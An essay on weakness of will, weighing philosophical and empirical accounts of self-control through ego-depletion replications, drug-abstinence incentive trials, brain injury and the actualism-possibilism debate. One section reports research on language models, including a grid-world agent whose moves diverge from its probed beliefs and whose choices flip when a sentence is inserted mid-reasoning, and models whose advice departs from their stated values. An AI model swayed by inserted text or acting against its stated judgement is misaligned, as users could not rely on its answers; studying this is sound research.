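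which is exactly what the evening was worth in the cost model. If she doesn't count the two selves' effort as a loss, the match holds for every menu. (With the original numbers there is no contest, since the planner also prefers the videos.)

We therefore can't tell from how Mara ranks her evenings in advance whether she expects to bear a cost or run a risk, or whether she is one agent or two. We could settle the first question by watching her for several weeks, because she finishes every time in the cost model and about one evening in seven in the contest.

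But this wouldn't tell us how many agents there are, because a single agent who sometimes slips, like Sripada's drinker with his 200 urges, would also finish on some evenings and not on others. To show two selves, we would need evidence about each of them separately, such as a bargain that only one of them keeps.

### Any goals fit any behaviour

These tests all assume we know something about how Mara judges her options. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer could learn without that assumption. Their observer is a machine built to infer a person's goals from her behaviour. To make its task as easy as possible, they give it a complete description of what she would do in every situation, which for Mara would include the one with the gunman. The machine then has to separate her behaviour into goals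 and a "planner", the process that turns her goals into actions, including its biases and mistakes.

They prove that any goals fit any behaviour, given a suitable planner. The proof takes one line. Choose whatever goals you like, and pair them with a planner that ignores goals and always produces what Mara does. These three accounts of her, for example, all fit perfectly:

- She wants to do exactly what she does, and she never makes a mistake.
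- She wants nothing, and she acts from fixed routines.
- She wants the opposite of everything she does, and she always picks the action that is worst by her own standards.

The first account is an extreme version of Caplan's view. The one we have been describing, in which Mara wants to finish but is bad at resisting videos, is a fourth. Observing more of her behaviour could not give us a reason to prefer it to the others.

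Choosing the simplest account doesn't settle which one is right. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the goals and the planner together. Once a program contains Mara's behaviour, it needs only a few more lines to produce any of the three accounts above, so all of them are close to the shortest possible. Reversing both the goals and the planner in any account also gives another account of about the same length. For example, an account in which Mara wants a job and mostly acts sensibly is about as simple as one in which she wants to stay unemployed and mostly acts against that wish.

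They also argue that the account we would accept is longer than the silly ones, because it has to specify every bias and its size. In one experiment, for instance, irrelevant numbers affected what people would pay for chocolate more than what they would pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this last step only as a conjecture. But even without it, we couldn't pick out the sensible account by its simplicity, because it would at best be as simple as the silly ones.

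When a beginner at chess loses her queen, nobody infers that she wanted to lose it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that observation alone can't supply these. We can still know what Mara wants, but only by making such assumptions. Caplan also has to assume that people don't systematically fail to pursue what they want. He can't defend this assumption by pointing to more behaviour, because the rival accounts predict the same behaviour.

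The economists' models also make an assumption of this kind when they take Mara's judged values from how she ranks her options in advance, when nothing is tempting her. That seems reasonable for Mara, because she still agrees with the ranking at midnight. It is less reasonable for the man in Shefrin and Thaler's example who wants fish at three o'clock and meat at dinner, because he has no particular reason to trust his afternoon preference.

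Assumptions about the form of a person's mistakes can also help. If we assume that a person's limit stays the same whichever options she faces, we can learn a lot about what tempts her from a few choices. In an example from Masatlioglu and colleagues with four options, a ranking made in advance and three choices between pairs leave only 2 of the 24 possible orders of temptation.

### Assuming options that weren't there

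An observer can also be wrong about which options a person had. In a 2020 paper, Rachel Freedman, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan studied this error in robots that infer people's preferences from their choices. They found that some mistakes about the available options do no harm on average, while others lead the robot to believe the opposite of the truth.

In the limit model, Mara can only tidy or watch videos that evening, and she tidies. An observer who thinks she could also have finished will conclude that she ranks tidying above finishing, when she judges the opposite. To help her get what she wants, he might offer to help her tidy the desk.

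The opposite mistake is safer. Suppose she could have finished but chose to tidy, and the observer thinks she couldn't have finished. He concludes only that she prefers tidying to videos, which is true, but he misses the more interesting fact that she also chose tidying over finishing. When we aren't sure whether someone could have done something, we should hesitate to infer much from their not doing it.

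### A language model that walks into walls

Observers can rarely check what a person believed at the moment she acted. Researchers have more access to a language model because they can record its internal activity. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used such recordings to separate three explanations of a bad move. The model may misjudge the situation, prefer the wrong outcome, or have sound beliefs and preferences that fail to determine what it does.

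Okcu and colleagues tested gpt-oss-20b, a small model that OpenAI released for anyone to run, on a 9 × 9 grid with walls. The model had to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. At each step it received the whole grid as text, wrote out some reasoning and picked a direction. They analysed 3,194 moves from 200 attempts.

The researchers estimated the model's beliefs by training classifiers, called probes, to detect from its internal activity where it was, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. They estimated its preferences by looking for the values of the squares that would best explain its moves. They then calculated a "belief-action gap" for each move, which is how much less value the move had than the best move according to those beliefs and preferences.

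The average gap was 0.467 when the researchers made the model move immediately and 0.268 when they let it reason first. Although reasoning narrowed the gap, the probes indicated that it left the model with a less clear idea of where it was. In situations the probes hadn't been trained on, they identified the model's exact square 34.8% of the time before it reasoned and 13.1% afterwards. In three other cases, the model moved towards a wall even though, when asked separately, it correctly answered that a wall was in the way.

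The wall cases may only look like knowing what to do and not doing it. The researchers asked their question in a separate run, and the question may have brought out information that the model hadn't used when it moved. Similarly, a friend who asks Mara at ten o'clock what she should be doing may remind her of something she hadn't been thinking about.

The size of the gap is also hard to interpret. Okcu and colleagues inferred the model's preferences from the same behaviour whose faults they wanted to diagnose, so they had to assume a particular link between preferences and moves, as Armstrong and Mindermann would expect. The inferred preferences predicted only 29.2% of new moves before reasoning and 45.2% after, when random guessing among four directions would get 25%. Okcu and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements don't identify the cause of each failure, and they studied only one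 model on one main grid.

In the grid, unlike in Mara's evening, the researchers know the best move at every step. In an additional experiment with a four-room layout, they fitted the same kind of preference model to the best moves instead of the actual ones, and its accuracy rose from 45.4% to 96.0%. The language model's internal activity therefore contained enough information to identify the best move almost every time. That doesn't prove that the language model could have used this information.

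Researchers can also estimate a model's preferences by asking it. Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026), in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, asked four language models which of ten values, such as security or achievement, they should encourage when advising people with various dilemmas. They then compared the answers with the advice the models gave. Having the models reason first made the match worse in three of the four, whereas reasoning had narrowed the gap on the grid. The two results are compatible because this study took preferences from the models' statements and the grid study took them from moves. Whether an agent seems to act on its preferences can depend heavily on how those preferences were estimated.

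Okcu and colleagues also tried to change the model's choice partway through its reasoning by inserting a sentence claiming that its second choice was correct. The model switched every time when its first choice had a probability below 70%, and it still switched in 62.5% of cases when that probability was 95% or more. A neutral sentence changed its choice in only 9.6% of cases. Under Smith's test, ability depends on what an agent does across many similar situations, so the model could usually have made its second choice easily. But an agent that does whatever the last sentence recommends may have no more control over its moves than one that can't change them.

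## What experiments on willpower and incentives show

Researchers can study cases like Mara's indirectly, by tiring people out or paying them and observing what they do. Tiring people out tests whether self-control runs down with use, as Levy's account of weakness requires. Paying them tests whether people who keep failing could succeed if more were at stake.

### Does self-control run out?

In 1998 the psychologist Roy Baumeister and his colleagues proposed that self-control draws on a limited resource, so that using it on one task leaves less for the next. They called this ego depletion. In their best-known experiment, hungry students sat in front of fresh chocolate cookies and a bowl of radishes. Students who had to eat only the radishes then gave up on an unsolvable puzzle after about 8 minutes, while those who had eaten cookies lasted about 19.

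Englert and Bertrams (2021), in *Again, No Evidence for or Against the Existence of Ego Depletion*, describe the design that became standard. One group starts with a task that requires self-control, such as naming the ink colour of the word "red" printed in blue. The other group does an easy version in which the words and colours match. Both groups then do a second task that requires self-control. If the first group does worse on it, the first task seems to have used something up.

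For years the evidence looked strong. *Understanding Performance Decrements in a Letter-Canceling Task* recounts an early meta-analysis that pooled 198 tests from 83 studies. The average effect was d = 0.62, a difference of 0.62 standard deviations between the two groups' scores. With an effect of that size, a random person from the depleted group does worse than a random person from the other group about 67% of the time. But small studies that find nothing often go unpublished, because journals prefer positive results. Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2016), in *Misguided Effort with Elusive Implications*, acknowledge that when other researchers corrected their meta-analysis for unpublished studies, the effect was close to zero.

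Martin Hagger and colleagues then organised a replication in 23 laboratories with 2,141 participants. Participants did an easy or a hard task involving the letter "e", then took a test of how quickly and steadily they responded to conflicting signals. *A multilab preregistered replication of the ego-depletion effect* (2016) reports an effect of d = 0.04, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.15. In a commentary of the same title, Dang (2016) objected that the hard version of the task left out an important step. In the original task, people first got used to crossing out every "e" and then had to override the habit.

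Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues (2021), in *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, restored that step. At 20 of their 36 laboratories, participants crossed out every "e" for seven minutes. Half of them then had to skip some, depending on whether a vowel was nearby, while the rest carried on as before. Everyone then tried to trace three figures, two of them impossible, without lifting the pen, and the researchers recorded how long they persisted and how many attempts they made. At the other 16 laboratories, participants wrote a story about a trip, and half of them had to avoid any word containing "a" or "n". Everyone then estimated quantities such as the number of seeds in a watermelon.

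Vohs and colleagues tested 3,531 participants and found an overall effect of d = 0.06, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.14. The data were about four times more likely if there was no effect than if the effect was around 0.30. These results excluded 30% of the participants under rules set in advance. With everyone included, the effect was 0.08 and statistically significant, but still tiny. At that size, a depleted person would do worse than an undepleted one about 52% of the time.

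In *The Triumph of Ego Depletion*, Baumeister replies that most of the failed replications didn't deplete anyone, so they didn't test the theory. The 2021 results partly support him. Participants found the story without "a" and "n" much harder than the ordinary one, yet it had almost no effect on their estimates (d = 0.01), so a task can be hard without depleting people. But the depletion tasks made participants only slightly more tired than the easy ones, and the effect was larger among those who said they were tired. This last result is weak evidence because participants rated their fatigue after the second task, and those who had just done badly may have been more inclined to say they were tired.

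Baumeister also argues that luck can't explain hundreds of positive findings, because luck would have produced just as many in the opposite direction. That would be right if researchers published everything they found, but a researcher who expects tired people to do worse and finds that they do better may well decide the experiment went wrong and not publish the result.

### Forty minutes instead of five

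Dang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) later tested a much longer task in *Revisiting Ego Depletion*. Participants spent 30 to 40 minutes on a task in which they had to look away from a sudden signal. They then had to press a button for some signals and hold back for others. Across 14 samples and 2,078 people, the effect size was between 0.31 and 0.35, with hardly any variation between samples. At that size, a depleted person would do worse than a non-depleted person about 59% of the time.

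Baumeister thinks this settles the matter in his favour. The psychologist Michael Inzlicht, one of the theory's best-known critics, also accepts the result in *Congratulations, You've Discovered Fatigue*. But he thinks Dang and colleagues measured ordinary mental fatigue, which psychologists have studied for over a century. The original theory said that a few minutes of resisting cookies could drain a special resource. Inzlicht thinks most of the thousand or so studies that relied on such short tasks are still worthless, and that researchers must test each of their claims again. He seems to be right, since finding an effect after 40 minutes of hard work doesn't show that five minutes would produce one.

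It isn't clear that duration matters, though. If self-control drains with use, the depletion effect should grow the longer someone works. *Ego Does Not Deplete over Time* reports an online experiment that tested for this growth and didn't find it.

For our purposes, it matters more whether tired people are unable to control themselves or just less willing. Inzlicht says the leading theories of fatigue favour unwillingness. Baumeister largely agrees, though he defends the idea that willpower draws on a limited resource. Like Levy, he thinks depleted people are saving energy rather than out of it, because a good incentive restores their performance. His evidence dates from the years when short tasks were standard, so it is less secure than he suggests. Dang and colleagues' experiment would be worth repeating with a large reward for half of the participants.

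Studies of longer periods of work also mostly suggest that fatigue makes self-control more demanding. Antonius Wiehler and colleagues (2022) found that people given hard tasks for more than six hours became more inclined to choose a smaller immediate reward over a larger later one. Glutamate, a by-product of brain activity, also built up in a brain region needed for the work. Grace Steward, Vikram Chib and colleagues (2025) found that 28 people who had tired themselves out on memory tasks were more likely to turn down extra money for further hard work. The title of another recent paper, *Exercising self-control increases responsivity to hedonic and eudaimonic rewards*, suggests that temptations may also become more attractive.

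One small study fits this picture less well. In *Extended Cognitive Load Induces Fast Neural Responses Leading to Commission Errors*, 25 people did two 45-minute blocks of hard tasks in one session and two of easy tasks in another. The paper links the long mental load to commission errors, which are button presses made when the person should have held back. Motivation fell about as much after the easy blocks as after the hard ones, so lower motivation probably doesn't explain any extra errors after the hard blocks. Some loss of control may therefore be more than reluctance. But mistakenly pressing a button in a fraction of a second is very different from watching videos all evening, and Mara wasn't tired.

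### What effort measures

If effort doesn't use up a fuel, we need another explanation of why it feels bad. *An opportunity cost model of subjective effort and task performance* (Kurzban, Duckworth and colleagues, 2013) proposes that the feeling tracks what a person is giving up. On this account, Mara could use the mental capacities she needs for the form on something else, and the more attractive the alternative is, the more effortful the form feels.

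People always have an alternative to the task, since they can daydream anywhere. *Feeling the force* explains that a hard task leaves less room for daydreaming than an easy one, so the model predicts that it will feel more effortful. If the reward for a task is fixed, the balance also gets worse the longer someone works, until they withdraw their effort. The model therefore predicts much of what ego depletion was meant to explain, without assuming that anything runs out.

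On this view, Mara's form feels hard at home partly because the videos are one click away, so it should feel easier on a train with no signal. Her failure is then a choice, since she could have given up the videos for a better job. As in the cost model, though, she is akratic only if her verdict doesn't already take giving up the videos into account.

Shenhav, Botvinick and Cohen (2013), in *The expected value of control*, treat the amount of control as itself something the brain selects. They propose that a region near the front of the brain, the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, estimates the value of each possible level of control:

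$$\text{EVC} = \sum_i \Pr(\text{outcome}_i \mid \text{control})\,\text{Value}(\text{outcome}_i) - \text{Cost}(\text{control})$$

The brain then applies whichever level of control has the highest value. Suppose Mara can apply slight, moderate or full control to filling in the form, and that failing to finish it is worth nothing.

| Control | Chance of finishing | Cost | Net value if finishing is worth 30 | Net value if finishing is worth 60 |
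|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slight | 20% | 1 | 5 | 11 |
| Moderate | 50% | 5 | 10 | 25 |
| Full | 90% | 20 | 7 | 34 |

If finishing is worth 30 to Mara, she applies moderate control and fails half the time, even though she tries. If it is worth 60, she applies full control and usually succeeds. This gives a possible answer to Watson, who thought that a person who could have tried harder but didn't consider it worth the effort must have changed her mind. The process that sets Mara's effort may use a lower value for the job than the one she would give if a friend asked.

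Shenhav and colleagues' model explains a failure of control as unwillingness to make the effort rather than inability, provided that enough effort would produce the control needed. The model could also account for inability if we added a maximum level of control. *An Integrative Model of Effortful Control* proposes something like this, in which the parts of the brain that do effortful work gradually weaken with time and overload. Someone who is unwilling to exert control at eight o'clock might therefore be unable to do so by midnight.

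In *What Is the Subjective Cost of Cognitive Effort?*, Westbrook, Kester and Braver (2013) had people choose between a harder task for more money and an easier one for less, and varied the amounts until they were indifferent. The amount of money someone gives up to avoid the harder task measures how reluctant she is to do it. This is useful because poor performance alone can't show whether a person lacked ability or motivation.

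### Paying people to stay off drugs

Addiction is a harder test of incentives, because many addicts say they can't stop. In a 1994 trial, Stephen Higgins and colleagues gave 40 people with cocaine dependence the same counselling. Half also received a voucher for each urine sample free of cocaine. The first voucher was worth $2.50, and the value rose with every clean sample but fell back to $2.50 after a positive one. Someone who stayed clean for 12 weeks could earn nearly $1,000 in goods. In the voucher group, 75% completed the 24-week programme, compared with 40% of the others, and the longest period of abstinence averaged 11.7 weeks, compared with 6.

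Kenneth Silverman and colleagues (1996) ruled out the possibility that the extra money helped just by making people's lives easier. They gave a control group vouchers that didn't depend on their drug tests. Of the patients who had to stay clean to earn the vouchers, 47% did so for at least seven weeks in a row, while only one patient in the control group managed more than two.

Silverman and colleagues then tested larger payments. In 1999 they recruited 29 patients who had not achieved lasting abstinence in an earlier voucher programme, and 22 completed the study. Each patient spent nine weeks with no payment for abstinence, nine with up to $382 available and nine with up to $3,480. When the largest payments were available, 45% of those who completed the study stayed off cocaine for at least four weeks. Only one patient did so with the smaller payments, and none did without payment.

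If the researchers had offered no more than $382, they could easily have concluded that nearly all these patients were unable to stop. The trial is good evidence against that conclusion for the 45%, and its result is what the cost model predicts. The evidence isn't conclusive, because in the limit model a prize can make someone able to take the better action by making it more tempting. This explanation is somewhat less likely here because vouchers are less exciting than cash. For the other 55%, we don't know whether a larger payment would have worked.

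Payment has produced weaker results in ordinary clinics. Nancy Petry and colleagues (2005) studied 415 users of cocaine or methamphetamine at eight community clinics, where some patients could draw for prizes when they tested negative. Of these patients, 18.7% stayed abstinent for all 12 weeks, compared with 4.9% of those given the usual treatment. The prizes nearly quadrupled the success rate, but more than four in five patients offered them were still counted as failures. About half left treatment early, which counted as failure whether or not they went back to drugs. A patient who stopped coming may have lost control, or may have decided that the prizes weren't worth the journey.

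Most of the benefit fades after the payments end. Meredith Ginley and colleagues (2021) combined 23 trials with long follow-ups, typically about 24 weeks after treatment. The odds of abstinence were 1.22 times as high for people who had received incentives as for those who had not. Smokers did better in a trial by Kevin Volpp and colleagues (2009), in which an employer offered them up to $750. At the main follow-up, 14.7% had quit, compared with 5% of colleagues without the offer. Six months later the figures were 9.4% and 3.6%.

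Relapse after the last payment is easy to explain if staying sober remained unpleasant and the payments had made it worthwhile. Caplan could explain it just as easily, since he would say that the drug's price had changed but the person's taste for it hadn't. The smaller number who stay abstinent may have weaker cravings after months without the drug, as Becker and Murphy's model predicts. The payments also brought part of the reward for abstinence forward by months or years, so they would help a person with present bias even if she had always been able to stop.

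### Five dollars or more crack

Carl Hart, a neuroscientist at Columbia University, offered people a choice between drugs and money. John Tierney described the experiments in the *New York Times* in 2013. Regular users of crack cocaine lived in a hospital ward for several weeks. Each morning they smoked a sample of that day's dose while blindfolded, so they couldn't see its size. Several times during the day, they could choose between another dose and $5, paid in cash or as a voucher when they left.

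Participants who could choose between more of the drug and money usually kept smoking when the dose was large, but often took the money when the dose was small. Hart found much the same with methamphetamine users, and when he raised the reward to $20, everyone chose the cash. Participants had already had some of the drug that day, and they turned down more for money that they might not see for weeks. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that one taste removes all control, and it suggests that their present bias wasn't overwhelming.

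The experiment shows less about giving up drugs altogether. A participant who took the $20 could have another dose soon and go back to crack after he left. He was also away from the people and places he associated with the drug. Above all, Hart's volunteers weren't trying to quit, so those who chose the crack may have been doing what they thought best.

### Heroin after Vietnam

In 1971 the US Army began testing soldiers for heroin and other drugs before they flew home from Vietnam, and made those who tested positive stay for detoxification. The sociologist Lee Robins and her colleagues interviewed nearly 900 of the men who returned that September. In their sample of ordinary enlisted men, about 20% had been addicted to narcotics in Vietnam. Of those, only about 5% became addicted again within ten months of returning, and about 12% within three years.

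Around half of the men who had been addicted used narcotics again after they came home, but most of them didn't become addicted again. That counts against the common belief that a former addict who takes heroin once will be unable to stop.

Heroin was cheap and pure enough to smoke in Vietnam, but the soldiers came home to a country where it was expensive and most users injected it. They also had families and jobs at home, and were no longer in a war. Caplan can say that they preferred heroin in Vietnam but not at home, but the same men would also have recovered after the war if it had made sobriety almost unbearable or temptation impossible to resist. Robins's figures are strong evidence that heroin addiction needn't be permanent, but they don't show that an addicted soldier could have stopped while he was still in Vietnam.

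### Choice, purpose and compulsion

Gene Heyman argues in *Addiction: A Disorder of Choice* (2009) that addiction is voluntary because it responds to its consequences. By this standard, a wink is voluntary and a reflexive blink isn't, because only the wink depends on what it will get the person. He relies on trials and also on surveys, which show that most people who have been addicted eventually stop, often without treatment. Catalina Lopez-Quintero and colleagues (2011) estimated from a large American survey that half of all cases of cocaine dependence ended within about 5 years, half of alcohol cases within about 14, and half of nicotine cases within about 26.

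Heyman doesn't think addicts choose well. He distinguishes between choosing the best option for the moment and choosing the best pattern over time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that for someone who is clean, a sober day is worth 10 and a day of drug use is worth 12. After months of use, the drug does less for him and the rest of his life is worse, so a sober day is worth 3 and a day of use 5. If he considers only today, the drug is always better by 2. But a long run of sober days gives him 10 a day, and a long run of use gives him only 5.

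The addict in Becker and Murphy's model takes all this into account, but Heyman's addict often doesn't, because nothing about a single day draws his attention to the pattern. If he thinks only about today, he isn't acting against his judgement. But if he knows the sober pattern is better and still chooses one day at a time, he is akratic, and Heyman's account describes his mistake without fully explaining it.

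The philosopher Hanna Pickard also thinks that most addicts keep some control, but she puts more emphasis on what drugs do for them. In *The Purpose in Chronic Addiction* (2012), she argues that many people who don't recover have other psychiatric problems and little to look forward to, and use drugs to relieve their distress. If such a person quits, he loses the relief and may get little in return. He can abstain, but only by going through a hardship that most people who judge him have never faced. Pickard therefore thinks that clinicians should hold patients responsible for their drug use without blaming them.

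Defenders of the view that addiction is compulsive, such as Nora Volkow, who directs the US National Institute on Drug Abuse, object that this underestimates changes in the brain. She argued in 2016, with George Koob and Thomas McLellan, that repeated drug use weakens the response to ordinary rewards, makes withdrawal more distressing and impairs the regions that restrain impulses. Markus Heilig and colleagues (2021) add that recovery doesn't show that a condition wasn't a disease, and that surveys include many cases milder than those treated in clinics. Findings about the average survey respondent may therefore not apply to a patient who has relapsed ten times.

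Still, these brain changes could just as well make abstinence difficult as impossible. In 2013, Holton and the neuroscientist Kent Berridge defended a middle position, arguing that addictive drugs can produce a powerful craving that doesn't depend on how much the person expects to enjoy the drug. The craving can therefore continue after he has concluded that the drug is bad for him. He can resist it with self-control, but this takes sustained effort.

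The trials seem to fit best with the view that most addicts can probably resist most of the time if the reward is large enough and comes soon enough. But many don't respond to the rewards they have been offered, and the trials don't show whether these people are unable to stop or would need more than a clinic can pay.

### When a drug or an injury changes control

Caplan describes ADHD as a dislike of work and a taste for variety. Stimulants change how people with ADHD behave. Samuele Cortese and colleagues (2018) combined 133 medication trials in which clinicians rated patients' symptoms. In children, methylphenidate reduced symptoms by about 0.78 standard deviations more than a placebo did, and amphetamines by about 1.02. The effects in adults were smaller, at 0.49 for methylphenidate and 0.79 for amphetamines.

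A drug that helps someone concentrate may do so by raising a limit on how well she can control her attention, or by making work more rewarding or less of a strain. Some recent evidence supports the second explanation. Westbrook and colleagues (2020) found that methylphenidate made some healthy young adults more willing to do hard mental tasks for money, particularly those whose brains produced less dopamine. Benjamin Kay, Nico Dosenbach and colleagues (2025) compared brain scans of children who had or hadn't taken a stimulant that day. They found differences mainly in networks for arousal and reward, not in those usually associated with attention.

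Caplan could take this as support, since a drug that makes work more rewarding changes how much people like it. But a patient who always wanted to do her homework, and can now get through it, would say that her goals are the same and the work is easier. We can describe the same change as a new preference for homework over games or as less difficulty in doing what she already judged best. If she had sought treatment for years, the second description is more useful because it explains why she takes the pill.

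Brain injury provides a much clearer case of inability. Some people with damage to the basal ganglia on both sides of the brain do almost nothing on their own initiative. They may sit for hours without moving or complaining of boredom, though they can walk, talk and carry out a task when somebody asks them to. Neurologists call this an auto-activation deficit.

Liane Schmidt, Mathias Pessiglione and colleagues (2008) tested 13 such patients with a handgrip. When told how hard to squeeze, they did as well as patients with Parkinson's disease. Both groups could then win different amounts of money by squeezing harder. Their skin responded similarly to the larger sums, which suggests that the 13 patients registered the difference. But only the Parkinson's patients squeezed harder for more money.

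Preference is a difficult explanation for this, since the patients seem to have cared about the money. The strain of squeezing doesn't explain it either, because they squeezed hard without pay when asked. They seem to have lost the connection between wanting something and starting to act. Caplan's test would probably miss this inability, because a man with a gun who shouts "Get up!" is giving an instruction as well as an incentive, and these patients respond to instructions.

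So people can be physically able to do something, have a reason to do it, and still be unable to start. But Mara spends her evening opening one video after another, which a patient with a severe auto-activation deficit would be unlikely to do unless someone told her to. If Mara has an inability, it is specific to the form, so this kind of brain damage isn't a good model for it.

Semaglutide, a drug for diabetes and obesity, seems to affect temptation more than initiative. In 2025 Christian Hendershot and colleagues published a nine-week trial in which 48 adults with alcohol use disorder received weekly injections of low-dose semaglutide or a placebo. Those on semaglutide reported less craving, and they drank less when the researchers offered them alcohol in a laboratory. In everyday life they had fewer drinks on the days they drank, but they didn't drink on fewer days.

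If semaglutide makes the next drink less appealing, every model predicts that people will drink less. Caplan would say that their taste for alcohol has weakened. In the cost model, stopping after two drinks is less of a strain, and in the limit model, they may now be able to stop. Perhaps semaglutide also made people feel full or slightly sick, in which case the drop in drinking had little to do with self-control. The participants hadn't come for treatment, so we can't assume that they thought they should drink less.

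Researchers could run a trial of semaglutide with people who are trying to drink less, and ask them on each sober evening how hard it had been to stay sober and how much they would have paid that morning to keep alcohol out of the house. If semaglutide lowered both answers, even among people who would have stayed sober without it, it would be making self-control easier.

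## Planning around a failure one foresees

Most people who expect to fail are not offered vouchers or injections. They have to decide what to take on, knowing how they have behaved before. In a 1986 paper, the philosophers Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter describe Professor Procrastinate, whom an editor invites to review a book. He is the best person for the job and has the time. But if he accepts, he will keep putting the review off and never write it, even though nothing will prevent him from doing so.

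Suppose, with invented numbers, that accepting a review and writing it is worth 10. Declining is worth 5, because the editor will find a less qualified reviewer. Accepting but not writing it is worth 0.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) sets out the two main answers to what he should do. Actualists say he should decline because, given what he would do after each reply, declining would lead to an outcome worth 5 and accepting to one worth 0. Possibilists say he should accept because accepting is part of the best series of actions open to him, which is worth 10.

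Both sides can agree that he is able to write the review. They disagree about whether he should treat his later failure as a fact when he answers the editor, so showing that the failure would be a choice doesn't settle their dispute.

### The case for declining

If Procrastinate follows the possibilist's advice and accepts, he brings about the worst outcome. More than a book review is at stake in a similar case that Holly Smith published in 1978, in which a graduate student needs comments on a paper before a job talk. If Procrastinate agrees to comment but doesn't, the student gets no job offer, whereas if he declines, she gets mediocre comments from someone else and a second-rate offer. Possibilism implies that he should agree, and would do so even if her life depended on the offer.

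Possibilists reply that Procrastinate has an unconditional obligation to agree and write the comments, and a conditional one to decline given that he won't write them. The conditional obligation lets them give a sensible verdict on a person who is going to fail. But Procrastinate has to send one reply, and if he knows that he won't write the comments, only the conditional obligation can help him choose it.

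A friend who knew him well would also tell him to decline. The possibilist Fred Feldman accepts this, but he thinks good advice can be false. If a child always does the opposite of what we say, and hundreds of lives depend on his turning right, we shouldn't tell him to turn right, even though that is what he ought to do. This seems a fair point about advising other people, but it helps Procrastinate less when he advises himself, because he can't easily follow advice he believes is false.

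Christopher Woodard gives an example involving only a person's own interests. A nervous flyer would benefit most from buying a plane ticket and taking the flight, but if he buys the ticket, he won't board and will have wasted his money. Woodard finds it hard to believe that this is irrelevant to whether he should buy the ticket. Michael Zimmerman, a possibilist, answers that what a person can control is what matters in both moral and prudential cases, and the flyer can control whether he boards. But someone who had already wasted money on three tickets would be foolish to buy a fourth on the grounds that he can control whether he boards.

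Possibilism also has trouble with precautions. The encyclopedia describes Apathetic Andy, who will give money to charity tomorrow only if he spends tonight reading the philosopher Peter Singer. He could play video games tonight and still give the money tomorrow, but he wouldn't. Since both plans are equally good, possibilism permits the games. If reading Singer made the evening even slightly worse overall, possibilism would forbid it. By the same reasoning, Mara ought not to block the video sites if blocking them has any drawback for her and she could write just as well without the block. People who know their own weaknesses should probably reject that advice.

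### The case for accepting

Under actualism, Procrastinate's own fault seems to excuse him. A reliable colleague who received the same invitation would have to accept it, since she would write the review, while he doesn't have to, only because he is unreliable.

Worse, actualism can require people to do terrible things. Suppose a murderer will kill ten people tomorrow unless he kills one today, although he is able to kill nobody on either day. Actualism implies that he should kill someone today, but most people would say that he should kill nobody.

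Jackson and Pargetter try to keep what is right in both views. In a passage that *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009) quotes, they accept that Procrastinate ought to say no, and that he also ought to say yes and then write. He can't do both, but they point out that he can still do everything he ought to do. If he said yes and wrote, he would have had no obligation to say no, because that obligation depends on the fact that he wouldn't write if he said yes.

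People who hold this view have to deny that someone who ought to do two things together ought to do each of them. Procrastinate ought to accept and write, but it isn't true that he ought to accept. *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009) reports their explanation, which is that the options to compare depend on the question. If we ask only whether he should say yes, we compare saying yes with saying no, and he should say no. If we ask how he should spend the next three months, we compare longer courses of action, and he should accept and write. This describes well why both answers sound right. But when the editor's email arrives, he faces both questions, and the view gives no way to tell which one should decide his reply.

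### What he can settle today

Holly Smith distinguished two senses in which Procrastinate might be able to write the review. Suppose the invitation comes in January and the review is due in March. In the first sense, he is able to write it if he can accept in January and will be able to take each further step when its time comes. In the second, stricter sense, he is able to write it only if wanting in January to write it in March would lead him to do so. He might be able to write it in the first sense but not the second, because he will be able to write in March but nothing he resolves in January will get him to do it.

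Douglas Portmore and Jacob Ross base an intermediate view, securitism, on something like the stricter sense. Roughly, an action counts as an option for Procrastinate now only if some intention he could form now would secure it. On this view, he should treat later behaviour that he can't now secure as a fact to plan around, as he would someone else's behaviour. But he shouldn't treat his behaviour as fixed if he could change it just by deciding to.

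Securitism and actualism differ on a version of the story in which Procrastinate is considering a false promise. If he accepts, he will do so to let the student down, and he won't write the comments. But if he decided now to accept and write them, he would do both. Actualism implies that he should decline, because he wouldn't write the comments if he accepted. Securitism implies that he should accept and intend to write them, which seems right, since the only obstacle is a decision he is making now.

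If no decision he can make now would get the comments written, securitism tells him to decline. Critics object that he still escapes an obligation by being unreliable. He does, but it is hard to see what else he could usefully do in January. We can blame him for becoming so unreliable, as Watson would, and still advise him to say no.

Ross adds that a person should always do the best she can at the time. So if Procrastinate foolishly accepts, he should still write the review in March, and his earlier prediction that he wouldn't is no excuse. Ross thinks Portmore's version gets this wrong in some cases. In an example like Ross's, kidnappers will corrupt a woman called Sally, through no fault of hers. Nothing she intends today will ensure that she kills nobody in five years, but she can ensure that she kills one person instead of two. Portmore's view implies that this killing is permissible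 as of today but wrong when the time comes, while on Ross's view she ought never to do it.

### Control over now and later

In *Actualism Has Control Issues*, Cohen and Timmerman (2016) argue that actualists should adopt this kind of intermediate view. Their example is Suzy, a sadistic doctor whose patient, Sid, needs two injections. Two doses of a complete cure would give him a long life, and two doses of a partial cure would give him half as many years. He will die unless he gets two doses of the same cure. Suzy is in fact going to give him nothing. If she started the partial cure, she would finish it, but if she started the complete cure, she would withhold the second dose.

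Actualists say that Suzy should start the partial cure, even though she isn't going to give a first dose of anything. Yet they excuse her from starting the complete cure because she wouldn't give the second dose. Cohen and Timmerman stipulate that she has the same control over both doses, and they see no moral reason to treat her two refusals differently.

The same question arises for Procrastinate. Suppose he always says yes to editors and is about to do it again. Actualists say he should still say no, so they treat his later failure to write as fixed but not his reply.

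An actualist could answer that nobody has the same control over a later act as over an immediate one. A review due in three months is harder to control than an email, because Procrastinate may forget his resolution or lose interest. But an actualist who gives this answer accepts that control is what matters, and should make it part of the theory. Cohen and Timmerman suggest a version that does this, in which a person chooses among the courses of action that some set of present intentions would bring about. On this version, Suzy should give the complete cure if intending to give both doses would ensure that she gives them. Otherwise, she should start the partial cure.

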